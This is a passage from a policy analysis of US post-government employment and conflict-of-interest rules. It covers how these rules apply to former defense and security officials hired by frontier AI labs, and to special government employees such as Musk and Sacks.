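In year three, only the lifetime ban still applies. She may now ask the Army's top general for an entirely new AI program and name her employer as the obvious supplier. Federal ethics regulations generally treat successive contracts as separate matters unless one contemplated the other, and a prototype agreement usually does contemplate production. She would therefore probably have to leave negotiations over follow-on production to a colleague, though she could coach that colleague.

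Throughout the three years, the law restricts her as a messenger far more than as an adviser. The lab pays her for both.

### Behind-the-scenes advice

In an example from GAO, a former official who administered a contract may help the contractor with a matter involving that same contract, if she has no direct contact with the agency and shares no non-public information. The lifetime ban stops her from calling the agency about the matter, but she can draft what the contractor's employees will say to it.

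Whether a message counts as a communication from a former employee depends on whether the agency is meant to know who is behind it. In an example from the ethics regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a former employee writes a report for a client to give to her old agency. The report counts as a communication because, although she doesn't sign it, it carries her firm's name and she expects people at the agency to know that she wrote it. The same analysis presumably would not count if the client had put it in its own words.

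Congress could have written section 207 more broadly, as it did for some smaller groups in the same section. For a year, former trade negotiators may not "aid, or advise" anyone on the basis of certain confidential information, and former senior officials may not aid or advise a foreign government trying to influence American decisions. Company employees on loan to an agency face a similar limit on contracts with that agency after they return.

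Section 1045 looked like an attempt to close the gap for generals. Its ban extends to "lobbying activities", which include research and planning for a lobbying contact. The law firm Covington's *Revisions to the Department of Defense Revolving Door Rules* (2018) treated the ban on behind-the-scenes work as one of the section's main new features, along with its coverage of the entire Pentagon rather than just the officer's own service.

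The Pentagon then adopted a narrower reading in the Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), which applies the ban on supporting work only to lobbying outside the department. The retired general may help a colleague prepare for a meeting with the secretary of the Army, but not for a White House meeting about a Pentagon contract. The gap therefore remains inside the department, where her knowledge is most valuable.

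There is a serious argument for the narrow reading. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, considers section 1045 the most problematic of the rules it reviewed. It argues that a ban on background work could severely limit how departing officials earn a living and cut the Pentagon off from their expertise, though it notes that the Pentagon's reading has limited these effects. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Defense Secretary Shouldn't Undo McCain Law Restricting Lobbying*, objected when, by its account, the Pentagon quietly asked Congress during the COVID-19 crisis to loosen the section further.

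Advice is also the hardest activity to police. When a former official phones a colonel, someone in government knows about the call, but a conversation inside the lab's office stays private unless a colleague reports it. A wider ban might therefore deter careful people and barely affect the rest. Stopping the advice would require banning the job itself.

### Policy work

The lifetime and two-year bans apply to particular matters with specific parties. GAO notes that a particular matter can in principle include a policy aimed at a narrow group, such as the makers of military aircraft. But section 207 also requires that a specific party was already involved, and most policies don't involve one.

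Suppose the general had written an AI strategy telling the Army to buy frontier models from private labs instead of training its own. That decision might be worth more to the labs than any single agreement. She could still join one of them and, once the one-year contact ban and the lobbying ban had expired, argue for expanding the strategy. She could do the same with a requirement she drafted before any company had bid. The rules are therefore loosest at the stage where a senior official probably has the most influence.

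The lobbying ban has a similar limit. For contacts outside the Pentagon, it covers only matters in which the department is an identifiable party, such as a contract or a lawsuit. Under the Pentagon's instruction, a matter does not qualify merely because the department may benefit from or be affected by it. The retired general could therefore discuss export controls on AI chips or a federal rule on testing models with the White House in her first month, although both might matter a good deal to the Pentagon.

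### Rank, pay and contract size

The one-year contact ban and the lobbying ban apply to military officers only from one-star rank up, so neither covers a colonel. For civilians, the threshold is basic pay of 86.5 percent of a fixed rate for senior appointees. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found federal pay bunching below this threshold. The acquisition officials who made up most of GAO's count at large contractors were in grades that neither rule covers.

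Many of them would still face the lifetime ban, and some the pay ban. But a colonel who managed the general's AI program could retire, wait a year, and then visit his old office on the lab's behalf about a new product. If he had spent his last year in uniform in an unrelated post, he could make that visit immediately.

The Pentagon's instruction on the lobbying ban also exempts highly qualified experts, consultants, people on exchange programs and holders of some scientific posts, on the ground that their positions are not equivalent to a general's. An agency might use these kinds of appointment to bring in AI researchers. Career senior executives do not count as covered officials under the ban, so a retired general may lobby one in another part of the Pentagon, even one who runs the office she wants something from.

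The $10 million threshold also excludes smaller contracts. The one Burke steered to Next Jump was far below it, so the pay ban would not have delayed his job there even if he had signed the contract himself.

### Exceptions for science

Section 207 does not apply to communications made solely to provide scientific or technological information, if the agency has approved procedures for them. An agency head can also grant an exception by certifying that a former official has outstanding technical qualifications and that her participation would serve the national interest. The Pentagon applies the same exceptions to the lobbying ban.

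This allowance might be minor for a truck maker, but an AI lab's briefing on what its next model can do is both technical information and its best sales pitch. The word "solely" should exclude the pitch, but someone in the room would have to decide where the briefing ended and the pitch began.

The president can also waive the section 207 limits for officials who came from a government-owned, contractor-run laboratory, such as Los Alamos, and who return to it. No more than 25 serving officials may hold these waivers at once, and for two years after leaving government, each must report on the activities the waiver allowed. The provision was written for nuclear weapons laboratories, but it could also apply to an AGI project organized the same way.

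### Whether an other transaction agreement counts as a contract

Section 207 almost certainly covers the prototype agreement, so the general's lifetime ban applies to it just as it would to an ordinary purchase. The statute's list of particular matters includes contracts but is not exhaustive, and an agreement between the Army and a named lab is a matter with specific parties whatever its legal label.

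Whether the pay ban covers other transaction agreements is less certain. The ban refers to contracts, program managers and contracting officers, while an agreements officer signs an other transaction agreement. But the statute on prototype agreements treats them as procurements for the purposes of the chapter that contains the ban, so a lab would be unwise to assume that it is exempt. Lawyers could still dispute whether "contract" in the list of roles includes an agreement, or whether an agreements officer is a contracting officer.

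It is also unclear whether the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with OpenAI exceeds the $10 million threshold, because its ceiling was far above that amount and its initial commitment far below it. For ordinary contracts, the purchasing regulations use the estimated value at the time of award, including options, which would probably put such a deal over $10 million. But those regulations do not govern other transaction agreements such as this one, and an official who wanted to work for OpenAI would have a reason to count only the money committed at signing.

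### GAO's recommendation on section 1045

Since 2011, the Pentagon has required companies bidding for its contracts to affirm that their former defense officials comply with the post-employment rules. The requirement resulted from GAO's 2008 audit. The affirmation did not mention section 1045, which Congress passed in 2017, and in 2021 GAO recommended that the department consider adding it.

Pentagon officials had first told the auditors that this would be inappropriate because section 1045 is based on a lobbying law and is not specific to purchasing. They thought training and ethics advice were enough. GAO answered that the existing list already included rules not specific to purchasing, and that without the change the department might miss a chance to make companies share responsibility. The department agreed to the recommendation and, according to GAO, opened a rule-making case on September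 15, 2021, six days after the audit came out.

The change took effect a year later in the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2022), which added section 1045 to the list and clarified that companies must affirm compliance with all applicable post-employment rules, not just those listed. The department did not ask for public comment because it considered the change too minor to need it. The change probably was minor for the big contractors, since nine of the 11 that answered GAO's survey already had compliance programs covering section 1045.

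The affirmation requires fairly little. A company makes it only once, when it submits an offer, and only "to the best of its knowledge and belief". GAO had found that contractors' own lists missed many of the former officials on their payrolls. Since the requirement is part of the ordinary purchasing rules, it would not automatically appear in an other transaction agreement. *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DoD Officials* (2022) also covers only people the company expects to work on the resulting contract, so it would not cover a retired general who only advises the lab's chief executive on strategy.

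## Security officials who joined frontier AI labs

Since 2024, a former NSA director, a former Army secretary and dozens of less prominent officials have joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Their power varies considerably by post. A board member votes on what the company does, an adviser offers opinions and perhaps introductions, and a staff member may draft the company's offer to an agency or its policy on how the agency may use the product.

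### Board seats and trusts

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024. He had led the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. OpenAI put him on the board's new Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions (OpenAI, 2024). He was still a director in November 2026, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The board is very powerful on paper. It fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days.

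By August 2025, Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an outside body that has some power over Anthropic's board and is meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic cited Fontaine's work at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and his four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic says trustees hold no shares in the company and are paid only for their time.

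Anthropic set out the Trust's powers in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The trustees elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, Fontaine's say in choosing the board might matter little in a serious dispute with the founders.

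He also sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council, so he advises on one of the company's businesses while helping choose the people who oversee the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another trustee and a former California Supreme Court justice, has had an even closer tie to management. He has been both a trustee and, since August 2026, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who manages its relations with the US government.

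Chris Liddell, who joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, is a borderline case. He was deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, but before that he was chief financial officer of Microsoft and then General Motors, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) introduced him as a finance executive. Anthropic (2026) gave his experience of technology, public service and governance as its reason for choosing him. His power is considerable all the same, since he is one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

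### Advisers

Anthropic (2025) asked its advisory council to help find and develop uses of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and to deepen the company's partnerships with government. The 11 original members included a former deputy director of the CIA, the NSA's former head of cybersecurity and Patrick Shanahan, who was acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration. Another member, Jon Tester, had chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversees the defense budget, about $800 billion a year.

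Two of Anthropic's advisers had run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile: Lisa Gordon-Hagerty under President Trump and Jill Hruby under President Biden. When Anthropic announced their appointments, it said it was already working with the agency to stop its models from giving away nuclear secrets. The two could help the company improve those safeguards and also get access to agency officials.

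Some members also held outside positions. Shanahan was on the boards of Leidos, a large defense contractor, and CAE, which makes flight simulators. Roy Blunt, a former senator, was on the board of the cyber company Nightwing. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, so they were advising Congress on competition with China while also advising a company that promises to help America keep its technological lead. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether the members received pay or shares, or whether they had to stay out of any discussions.

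Winning contracts is a less likely reason for James Baker's appointment. From 2015 to 2025 he led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small internal think tank that studies long-term military trends and does not buy weapons. He became Anthropic's "strategist-in-residence" in 2026, during the company's six-month withdrawal from federal work, which the president had ordered. He leads analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. In Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, he said he had come to work on whether present institutions can last, which is fairly close to what he did before.

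Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, was much more involved in procurement. On November 2, 2026, he became OpenAI's senior counselor for national security modernization, a new post. He will advise the company's leaders, help its teams understand what security organizations need and meet government officials, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). Mint's *Who is Dan Driscoll?* also lists advising public bodies on policy changes that could speed up their adoption of AI among his duties.

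As Army secretary, Dan Driscoll managed a multibillion-dollar budget and tried to fix the Army's procurement system, according to Straight Arrow News' *Who is Dan Driscoll?* He therefore knows which obstacles slow new suppliers down, and he removed or tried to remove some of them. His contacts may be less useful than this knowledge, because he resigned after months of tension with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders may be reluctant to talk to him.

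### Staff who sell to agencies or shape policy

Katrina Mulligan heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. She was previously a senior civilian in the Pentagon office that oversees special operations. Sasha Baker, formerly of the Pentagon and the National Security Council, works on national security policy for the company. Both descriptions come from the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government.

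OpenAI's national security staff make sales and also help review proposed uses. OpenAI (2024), the company's account of its approach to national security work, describes a formal process in which its product policy and national security teams evaluate each proposed use. Former Pentagon officials at OpenAI can therefore influence what the company lets the Pentagon do. Caroline Zier, the former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, has a similar role.

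A former security official who reviews proposed uses for an AI lab may see them as her old department would, which reverses the usual worry about a shared outlook. She may approve something that a colleague without that background would refuse, but she may also be better at telling routine requests from alarming ones. There is no public record of these reviews, so outsiders cannot tell which happens more often.

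Other hires have little to do with arms purchases. OpenAI hired two people from the Commerce Department office that subsidizes chip factories: Morgan Dwyer, who had directed the assembly of its $39 billion investment portfolio, and Benjamin Schwartz, who had led its national security division. Joel Meyer came to Anthropic from the Department of Homeland Security, where he had set up an AI task force. He now heads Anthropic's sales and other work with civilian federal agencies.

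Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology and national security policy on President Biden's National Security Council before Anthropic hired him in 2025. The Daily Beast reported that the company had also taken on Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, as an adviser, and Benjamin Merkel, a White House liaison to the Senate, as a legislative analyst. They would know how the government's AI policy was made and who argued for what.

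OpenAI has also hired Dean Ball, who helped shape the second Trump administration's early AI policy as an adviser in the White House science office. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, he will lead a team called Strategic Futures, which works on the company's positions on frontier AI and on its internal governance. Ball has often criticized both the industry and the government, and OpenAI's strategy chief said they would not always agree.

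Thomas Lind was head of policy in the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and has since joined OpenAI. When he was preparing to leave in June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that his departure would further drain the administration of technical expertise. Apart from any bias the revolving door creates, such departures leave the remaining officials with less help in judging the labs' claims.

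The labs also hire people to guard against spies. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin takes most of these details from a Financial Times investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources.

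### Time since office

Several of these officials moved within months of leaving government. Nakasone retired in February 2024 (Roytburg, 2024), and Driscoll resigned in September 2026, according to Mint.

| Official | Left government | Joined the lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll | September 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 | One to two months |
| Lind | After mid-June 2026 | OpenAI, later in 2026 | A few months at most |
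| Nakasone | February 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Four months |
| Chhabra | By January 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Less than a year |
| James Baker | 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | About a year |
| Liddell | January 2021 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Five years |

All but Liddell moved within the two years that mattered in Emery and Faccio's study, where moves as quick as Driscoll's were not unusual.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned ethics limits when it announced its new board member, and neither Reuters nor Mint reported any for Driscoll. The statutory limits apply whether or not a company mentions them. As a retired four-star general, Nakasone could not lobby senior Pentagon officials for two years, until early 2026. Driscoll is presumably barred from asking the Army for anything on OpenAI's behalf until about September 2027. His duties include meeting government officials, so it would help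 to know which ones he meets.

The short gaps also raise the question of whether an official favored the lab while still in office. Nakasone had little chance to, since OpenAI banned military uses of its products until shortly before he retired. Driscoll's case is less clear, because OpenAI was selling to the Pentagon for most of his time as secretary. But a central Pentagon office, not the Army, made the June 2025 agreement with OpenAI, and no published evidence shows that he favored the company. Checking this would require the Army's contract files and records of his meetings.

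### The count of Biden officials

The only broad count covers officials from the Biden administration. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project found 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, though its newsletter names only two of the three at Palantir. The project's tracker, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), lists more than 100 people across the AI industry, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together account for fewer than half. The rest work for companies such as Amazon, or for chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies and investment firms.

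The count has limits as evidence about defense purchases, because most of the agencies on the list do not buy weapons. All nine officials counted at Meta came from the State Department or the White House, and one manages a child safety project. The researchers searched for former officials at AI companies, then judged from their titles whether they had been senior enough. Like POGO's method, this favors people with public profiles and gives no rate, so it cannot show how many senior Biden officials went to banks, universities or law firms instead. The group also acknowledges that cuts to the civil service may have forced out some officials who had planned to stay.

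The list also covers only one administration, so Driscoll, Ball and Lind are missing. The group chose this scope deliberately, because it wants to keep the people listed out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. It states this aim openly, and there is no sign that it inflated the figures, but a reader who saw only this list might conclude that most of the people moving between government and industry are Democrats.

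David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in a March 2026 post that Biden's AI staff had gone straight to Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that the post had almost 60 million views. Some of the best-known staff did go to Anthropic, but the Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI had hired 50% more Biden officials than Anthropic had.

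### Why the labs hire them

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cite security as the reason for these hires. OpenAI said that Nakasone would help it protect its training computers, its customers' data and its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that Nakasone was a "huge get" who knew a great deal about cybersecurity and China (*OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*).

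The threat is real. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 share filing that it had been a target of people applying for jobs under false identities, and that it expected more. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. The security explanation fits Mahairas and the "internal risk" staff very well and Nakasone fairly well, but it does not explain hiring a head of government partnerships. The better case for hiring Mulligan or Driscoll is that a supplier needs people who understand the customer, and that classified work needs staff who already hold security clearances.

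Edward Snowden called Nakasone's appointment a "willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI, Roytburg reported. He apparently feared that the company would help the NSA with surveillance. He gave no evidence of such a plan, and one director cannot hand over customers' data on his own. Still, his objection raises the possibility that a company will go easy on an agency one of its directors used to run, a bias that contract data would not show.

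Responsible Statecraft, a magazine published by the Quincy Institute, made the more familiar argument that Nakasone's move followed the pattern of officials moving between the Pentagon and the arms industry. To show the financial incentive, it cited a study that put the ceilings of US military and intelligence contracts with major technology firms at $53 billion or more between 2019 and 2022. Ceilings overstate the money involved, as OpenAI's own agreement later showed, but the incentive does not depend on the exact sum.

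The Revolving Door Project thinks the labs hire former officials to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts, but it does not identify a contract or rule that any of those officials influenced. The labs also lobby the government. By the project's figures, OpenAI spent $2.2 million on federal lobbying and another $660,000 on outside firms in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic spent $3.5 million and $1.5 million, respectively. One of Anthropic's outside firms, Ballard Partners, has ties to President Trump. Anthropic may have hired it for Republican contacts that its Biden-era staff could not supply.

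Those staff may even have hurt Anthropic. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. Anthropic spent months looking for a head of government relations and by June 2025 was close to choosing a Republican. An official's contacts lose much of their value when the other party is in power.

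Hiring these officials also makes sense as protection against a government that can do the labs serious harm, although both the companies and their critics tend to assume that the labs hire from a position of strength. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. Just Security reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation, but remained free to impose them on any lab's next model. About six weeks later, Anthropic appointed Cuéllar. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* presented the appointment as a response to this dispute and the one with the Pentagon.

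A company in that position has good reason to hire people who can interpret an official letter correctly and know whom to call about it. This could explain a lab's hiring even if the lab never sold the government anything. It explains the earlier appointments less well. Nakasone joined OpenAI two years before the Commerce Department acted, and most of the Biden officials Anthropic hired in 2025 arrived before its quarrels with the Trump administration became serious. The labs may have expected trouble, but nobody has shown that they did.

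The explanations are compatible, since one person can serve several purposes, but they predict different hiring patterns. Labs that mainly want protection from spies would keep hiring investigators whichever party is in power, while labs that mainly want access would replace one party's people with the other's after each election. OpenAI's hiring of Driscoll, Ball and Lind is a little evidence for access, though a company that wants current expertise would also look for people who have just left government.

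### Comparison with the prime contractors

The labs appear to hire far fewer former officials than the weapons makers do. GAO counted 315 former Pentagon officials at Raytheon alone, while the Revolving Door Project found 36 Biden officials from across the executive branch at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two counts are hard to compare because the Revolving Door Project looked only for senior people, so its list would omit, for example, a lieutenant colonel who had managed software contracts.

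None of the known hires above seems to have been a contracting officer or a program manager. They ran agencies, advised presidents, wrote policy or investigated spies. In this they resemble the four-star officers in Hartung and Fisher's study. Nakasone retired seven months after the period that study covers. He would have counted if the period had been longer and Hartung and Fisher had treated OpenAI as part of the arms industry.

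The difference may reflect what each kind of company needs from the government. A missile program runs for decades under detailed accounting rules, so the contractor wants people who know the rules. The labs' agreements with the Pentagon fall outside most of those rules. The labs most need officials to want their product and let them sell it, and former policymakers are better placed to help with that. If so, the labs' hires deserve attention more for their effect on what the government buys or restricts than on any one contract competition. As the labs win larger production contracts, they may begin to hire contracting staff as well.

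Palantir, which already holds large contracts with several departments, seems to be somewhere in between. The Revolving Door Project names two former officials there: Thomas Puppi, who directed cyber plans and operations at the Pentagon and is now a senior counselor, and Jared Lang, a former Homeland Security policy adviser who now helps customers use the software. The newsletter gives no figures for Google, xAI or Anduril, a maker of drones and other autonomous weapons. All three sell to the Pentagon, and they may hire fewer officials or announce fewer of the hires they make.

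## Special government employees from the technology industry

Nakasone and Driscoll left government before they joined OpenAI. A special government employee (SGE) can work for the government and a company in the same week, and the company may pay the SGE for both jobs.

Congress created special government employee (SGE) status in 1962, in the same law as the contact bans of section 207, so that agencies could get part-time help from experts who would not give up their careers. An SGE performs temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. Most SGEs still fit the original purpose. According to *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025), a bill summary by two Democratic critics of the status, around 97 percent of the roughly 40,000 SGEs sit on advisory committees. Technology executives held the status long before 2025. Eric Schmidt,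 for instance, served as an SGE on a Pentagon innovation board while he chaired Google's parent company.

### How the status works

A day counts toward the 130 if the government pays the SGE for it or the SGE does more than trivial work, so an hour of meetings counts the same as a ten-hour day. SGE status depends on how many days the agency expects the person to serve. Exceeding 130 days is therefore not in itself an offense, but it casts doubt on the original estimate and on whether the lighter rules that depend on it should apply.

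| | Full-time official | SGE | Outside adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | 130 days in 365 | None |
| Can a company pay for the government work? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bribery law for officials | Applies | Applies | Generally does not apply |
| Ban on matters affecting one's own finances | Applies, unless waived | Applies, unless waived | Does not apply |
| Limits on representing others before the government | Strict | Much looser | None from these laws |
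| Contact bans after leaving | Apply | Generally the same | Do not apply |
| Financial disclosure | Public for senior officials | Usually confidential | None |

Section 208 of the criminal code, the law Druyun admitted conspiring to break, bars federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer.

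Much depends on what counts as a particular matter. A plan to shrink every agency would affect a rocket company along with everyone else, so the company's owner could work on it. Canceling a rocket contract is clearly a particular matter. A rule for a single industry, such as cryptocurrency, usually counts too, because it affects a narrow class of companies.

An ethics waiver under section 208(b) lets officials work on a matter in which they have a financial stake. For most employees, the official who appointed them must find in writing that the stake is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. SGEs on advisory committees face an easier test, under which the need for their services must outweigh the possible conflict. In both cases the agency is supposed to consult the Office of Government Ethics but makes the decision itself.

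SGEs must disclose their finances publicly only if they are above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, and serve more than 60 days. In 2023 there were 38,913 SGEs, of whom 162 filed public reports and 30,334 filed confidential ones, according to GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Confidential filers list their shares but not the shares' value, which the waiver test depends on, so an ethics lawyer may not learn from the form whether a holding is worth $2,000 or $2 million.

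### Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency

Musk said in November 2024 that he would help cut the government as an outside volunteer, according to *What Musk's 'special' DOGE employment status means* (Bravender, 2025). Two weeks into the new administration, the White House announced that he was a special government employee. He was unpaid, according to WBHM's *Trump hired Musk as a 'special government employee.' Here's what that means*.

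Elon Musk's formal post was senior adviser in the White House. President Trump called him the leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), but administration officials said he held no position in the U.S. DOGE Service, the office at its center. He left in May 2025. An SGE who had worked every day since the inauguration, including weekends, would have reached day 130 on May 29.

Musk's companies depended on agencies that DOGE was reorganizing. Public Citizen's *Ethics Rules, or Lack Thereof, that Apply to "Special Government Employees"* put his federal contracts at $13 billion, and CBS News valued his stake in SpaceX at $136 billion and his stake in Tesla at $158 billion. A February 2025 presidential order required agency heads to consult their DOGE team leads when reviewing contracts for termination or changes.

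In practice, Musk was the first to judge whether he had a conflict of interest. The White House press secretary said that month that he would excuse himself if he came across one. The White House's own ethics office was formally responsible for overseeing his conflicts. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) asked that office about Musk in March and April, after members of Congress raised concerns. The White House replied that it had improved its processes, and OGE considered the matter closed. OGE had not reviewed the ethics program of any White House component since 2023, and its officials told GAO that several administrations had declined such reviews.

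GAO could not establish whether Musk had complied with the conflict-of-interest rules. The White House did not hand over disclosure forms for DOGE staff, and Musk did not answer two letters GAO sent to Tesla. The auditors identified 206 DOGE staff who held White House posts up to January 2026. At least 27 were special government employees, but the status of more than 150 others remained unknown.

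Nine agencies gave the auditors information on 64 DOGE staff, including disclosure forms for 38 of them. Many of the other 26 may have filed elsewhere, because staff on loan are supposed to file with their home agency. But reviewers never certified four of the public forms, and at least two of the people who filed them have since left. The Pentagon identified 16 DOGE staff, all special government employees (SGEs), and said it reviews every SGE's finances before appointment.

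The best-known court case over Musk's role concerned whether he had used powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that he probably had, in the closure of the government's foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended the judge's order within two weeks. Neither court decided whether his companies' interests had influenced him.

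Less than two months after Musk left, his AI lab, xAI, received one of the Pentagon's four July 2025 agreements, and SpaceX later signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks. No published evidence shows that Musk was involved in the xAI award. The contact bans apply to former special government employees, so Musk is permanently barred from lobbying the government on any contract he worked on personally and substantially, but he may pitch new ones.

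### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and remained a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. According to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), his role had shrunk during the transition because he did not want to leave the firm or take a full-time post that would require confirmation. He planned to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

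The White House counsel signed Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver on March 5, 2025. Sacks and Craft had already sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own. According to Fortune (2025), he and the firm had held Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and he had owned shares in the exchange Coinbase. He kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies, which the White House put at under 3.8 percent of his investment assets. It acknowledged that his work could affect their value but judged the share too small to matter.

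Whether a percentage is the right test is debatable. If Sacks's investment assets came to $1 billion, 3.8 percent would be $38 million, and a policy that raised the value of those stakes by 1 percent would earn him $380,000, more than most officials earn in a year. The best argument for using a percentage is that someone that rich may hardly notice $380,000. Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics for the total value of his investments because his disclosure form was not public.

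The waiver covered particular matters "of general applicability", meaning policies for the crypto industry as a whole. Under that wording, Sacks still could not have worked on a case about one company in which he had a stake, although The Lever called the waiver a blanket one.

In June 2025 the White House posted a memo on David Sacks's AI investments. Axios (2025) reported that he was selling his stakes in companies that build the underlying AI models and in the largest cloud companies, including xAI and Meta. But Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) cites public documents showing that he and his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

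A count of holdings is a poor measure of their value, and it includes both his own investments and his firm's. Many software startups also had some tie to AI by 2025. Even so, a policy that helps the whole industry would help most of these companies.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", because the government was promising not to prosecute conduct that would normally break section 208.

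Sacks responded on his podcast that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Dozens of technology figures defended him after The New York Times investigated his holdings. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wrote that he had never seen Sacks "sharper or more necessary".

The sales answer part of the criticism, since they removed Sacks's most obvious stakes in the frontier labs, but they do not answer Clark's objection to what he kept. Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The White House had written only that it had consulted the office and made the decision itself. The office later told GAO that since January 2025 it had received no waivers from the White House that required its review. It may have meant only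 that the law requires consultation, not approval, but that would give Sacks's claim little support.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. If Sacks had already sold his stakes in the big AI companies, they cannot explain his support. His remaining startup investments could explain it, as could a sincere belief that dozens of different state laws would slow the industry down. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of the order, told NPR that he worried less about Sacks's conflicts than about his judgment. He complained that Sacks cared only about the industry's dominance and not about public safety. This criticism is close to Kwak's idea of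 cultural capture, a problem that selling shares would not fix.

In a September letter released by Senator Warren's office (2025), eight members of Congress asked Sacks whether he had served more than 130 days. It was the administration's 167th business day, so he would have stayed within the limit only if he had worked on fewer than four in five weekdays. The White House said that it counted only the days he did his government job. Working half the year, or about 125 days, would have left him five days under the limit. A few weeks of answering official email from California could then have put him over if that work was more than trivial. The government has not published a count of his days.

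Axios reported in June 2026 that Sacks had left the White House job early that year for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Warren had already addressed him as the council's chair in March 2025, so the move mainly meant giving up the White House job. Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council aide who had worked alongside Sacks, was carrying on his agenda. As a council member, Sacks could qualify for the easier waiver test for advisory committees, although the council's advice to the president on technology can still affect his investments.

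### Gavin Kliger

On March 6, 2026, the Pentagon appointed Gavin Kliger, a computer scientist who had worked on Elon Musk's DOGE cuts, as its chief data officer. His duties include overseeing the department's day-to-day AI projects and working directly with the frontier labs, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts*. The appointment alarmed critics because he had reposted a white supremacist's content on social media.

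The Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the day before. Kliger took charge of relations with the labs just as the department was replacing Anthropic, and one of the labs competing for the work was xAI, founded by Elon Musk, whose project he had worked on. Section 208 covers financial interests, so having worked for Musk would not by itself require Kliger to stay out of decisions about xAI. No one has shown that he favored xAI.

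### What an ordinary appointment would not allow

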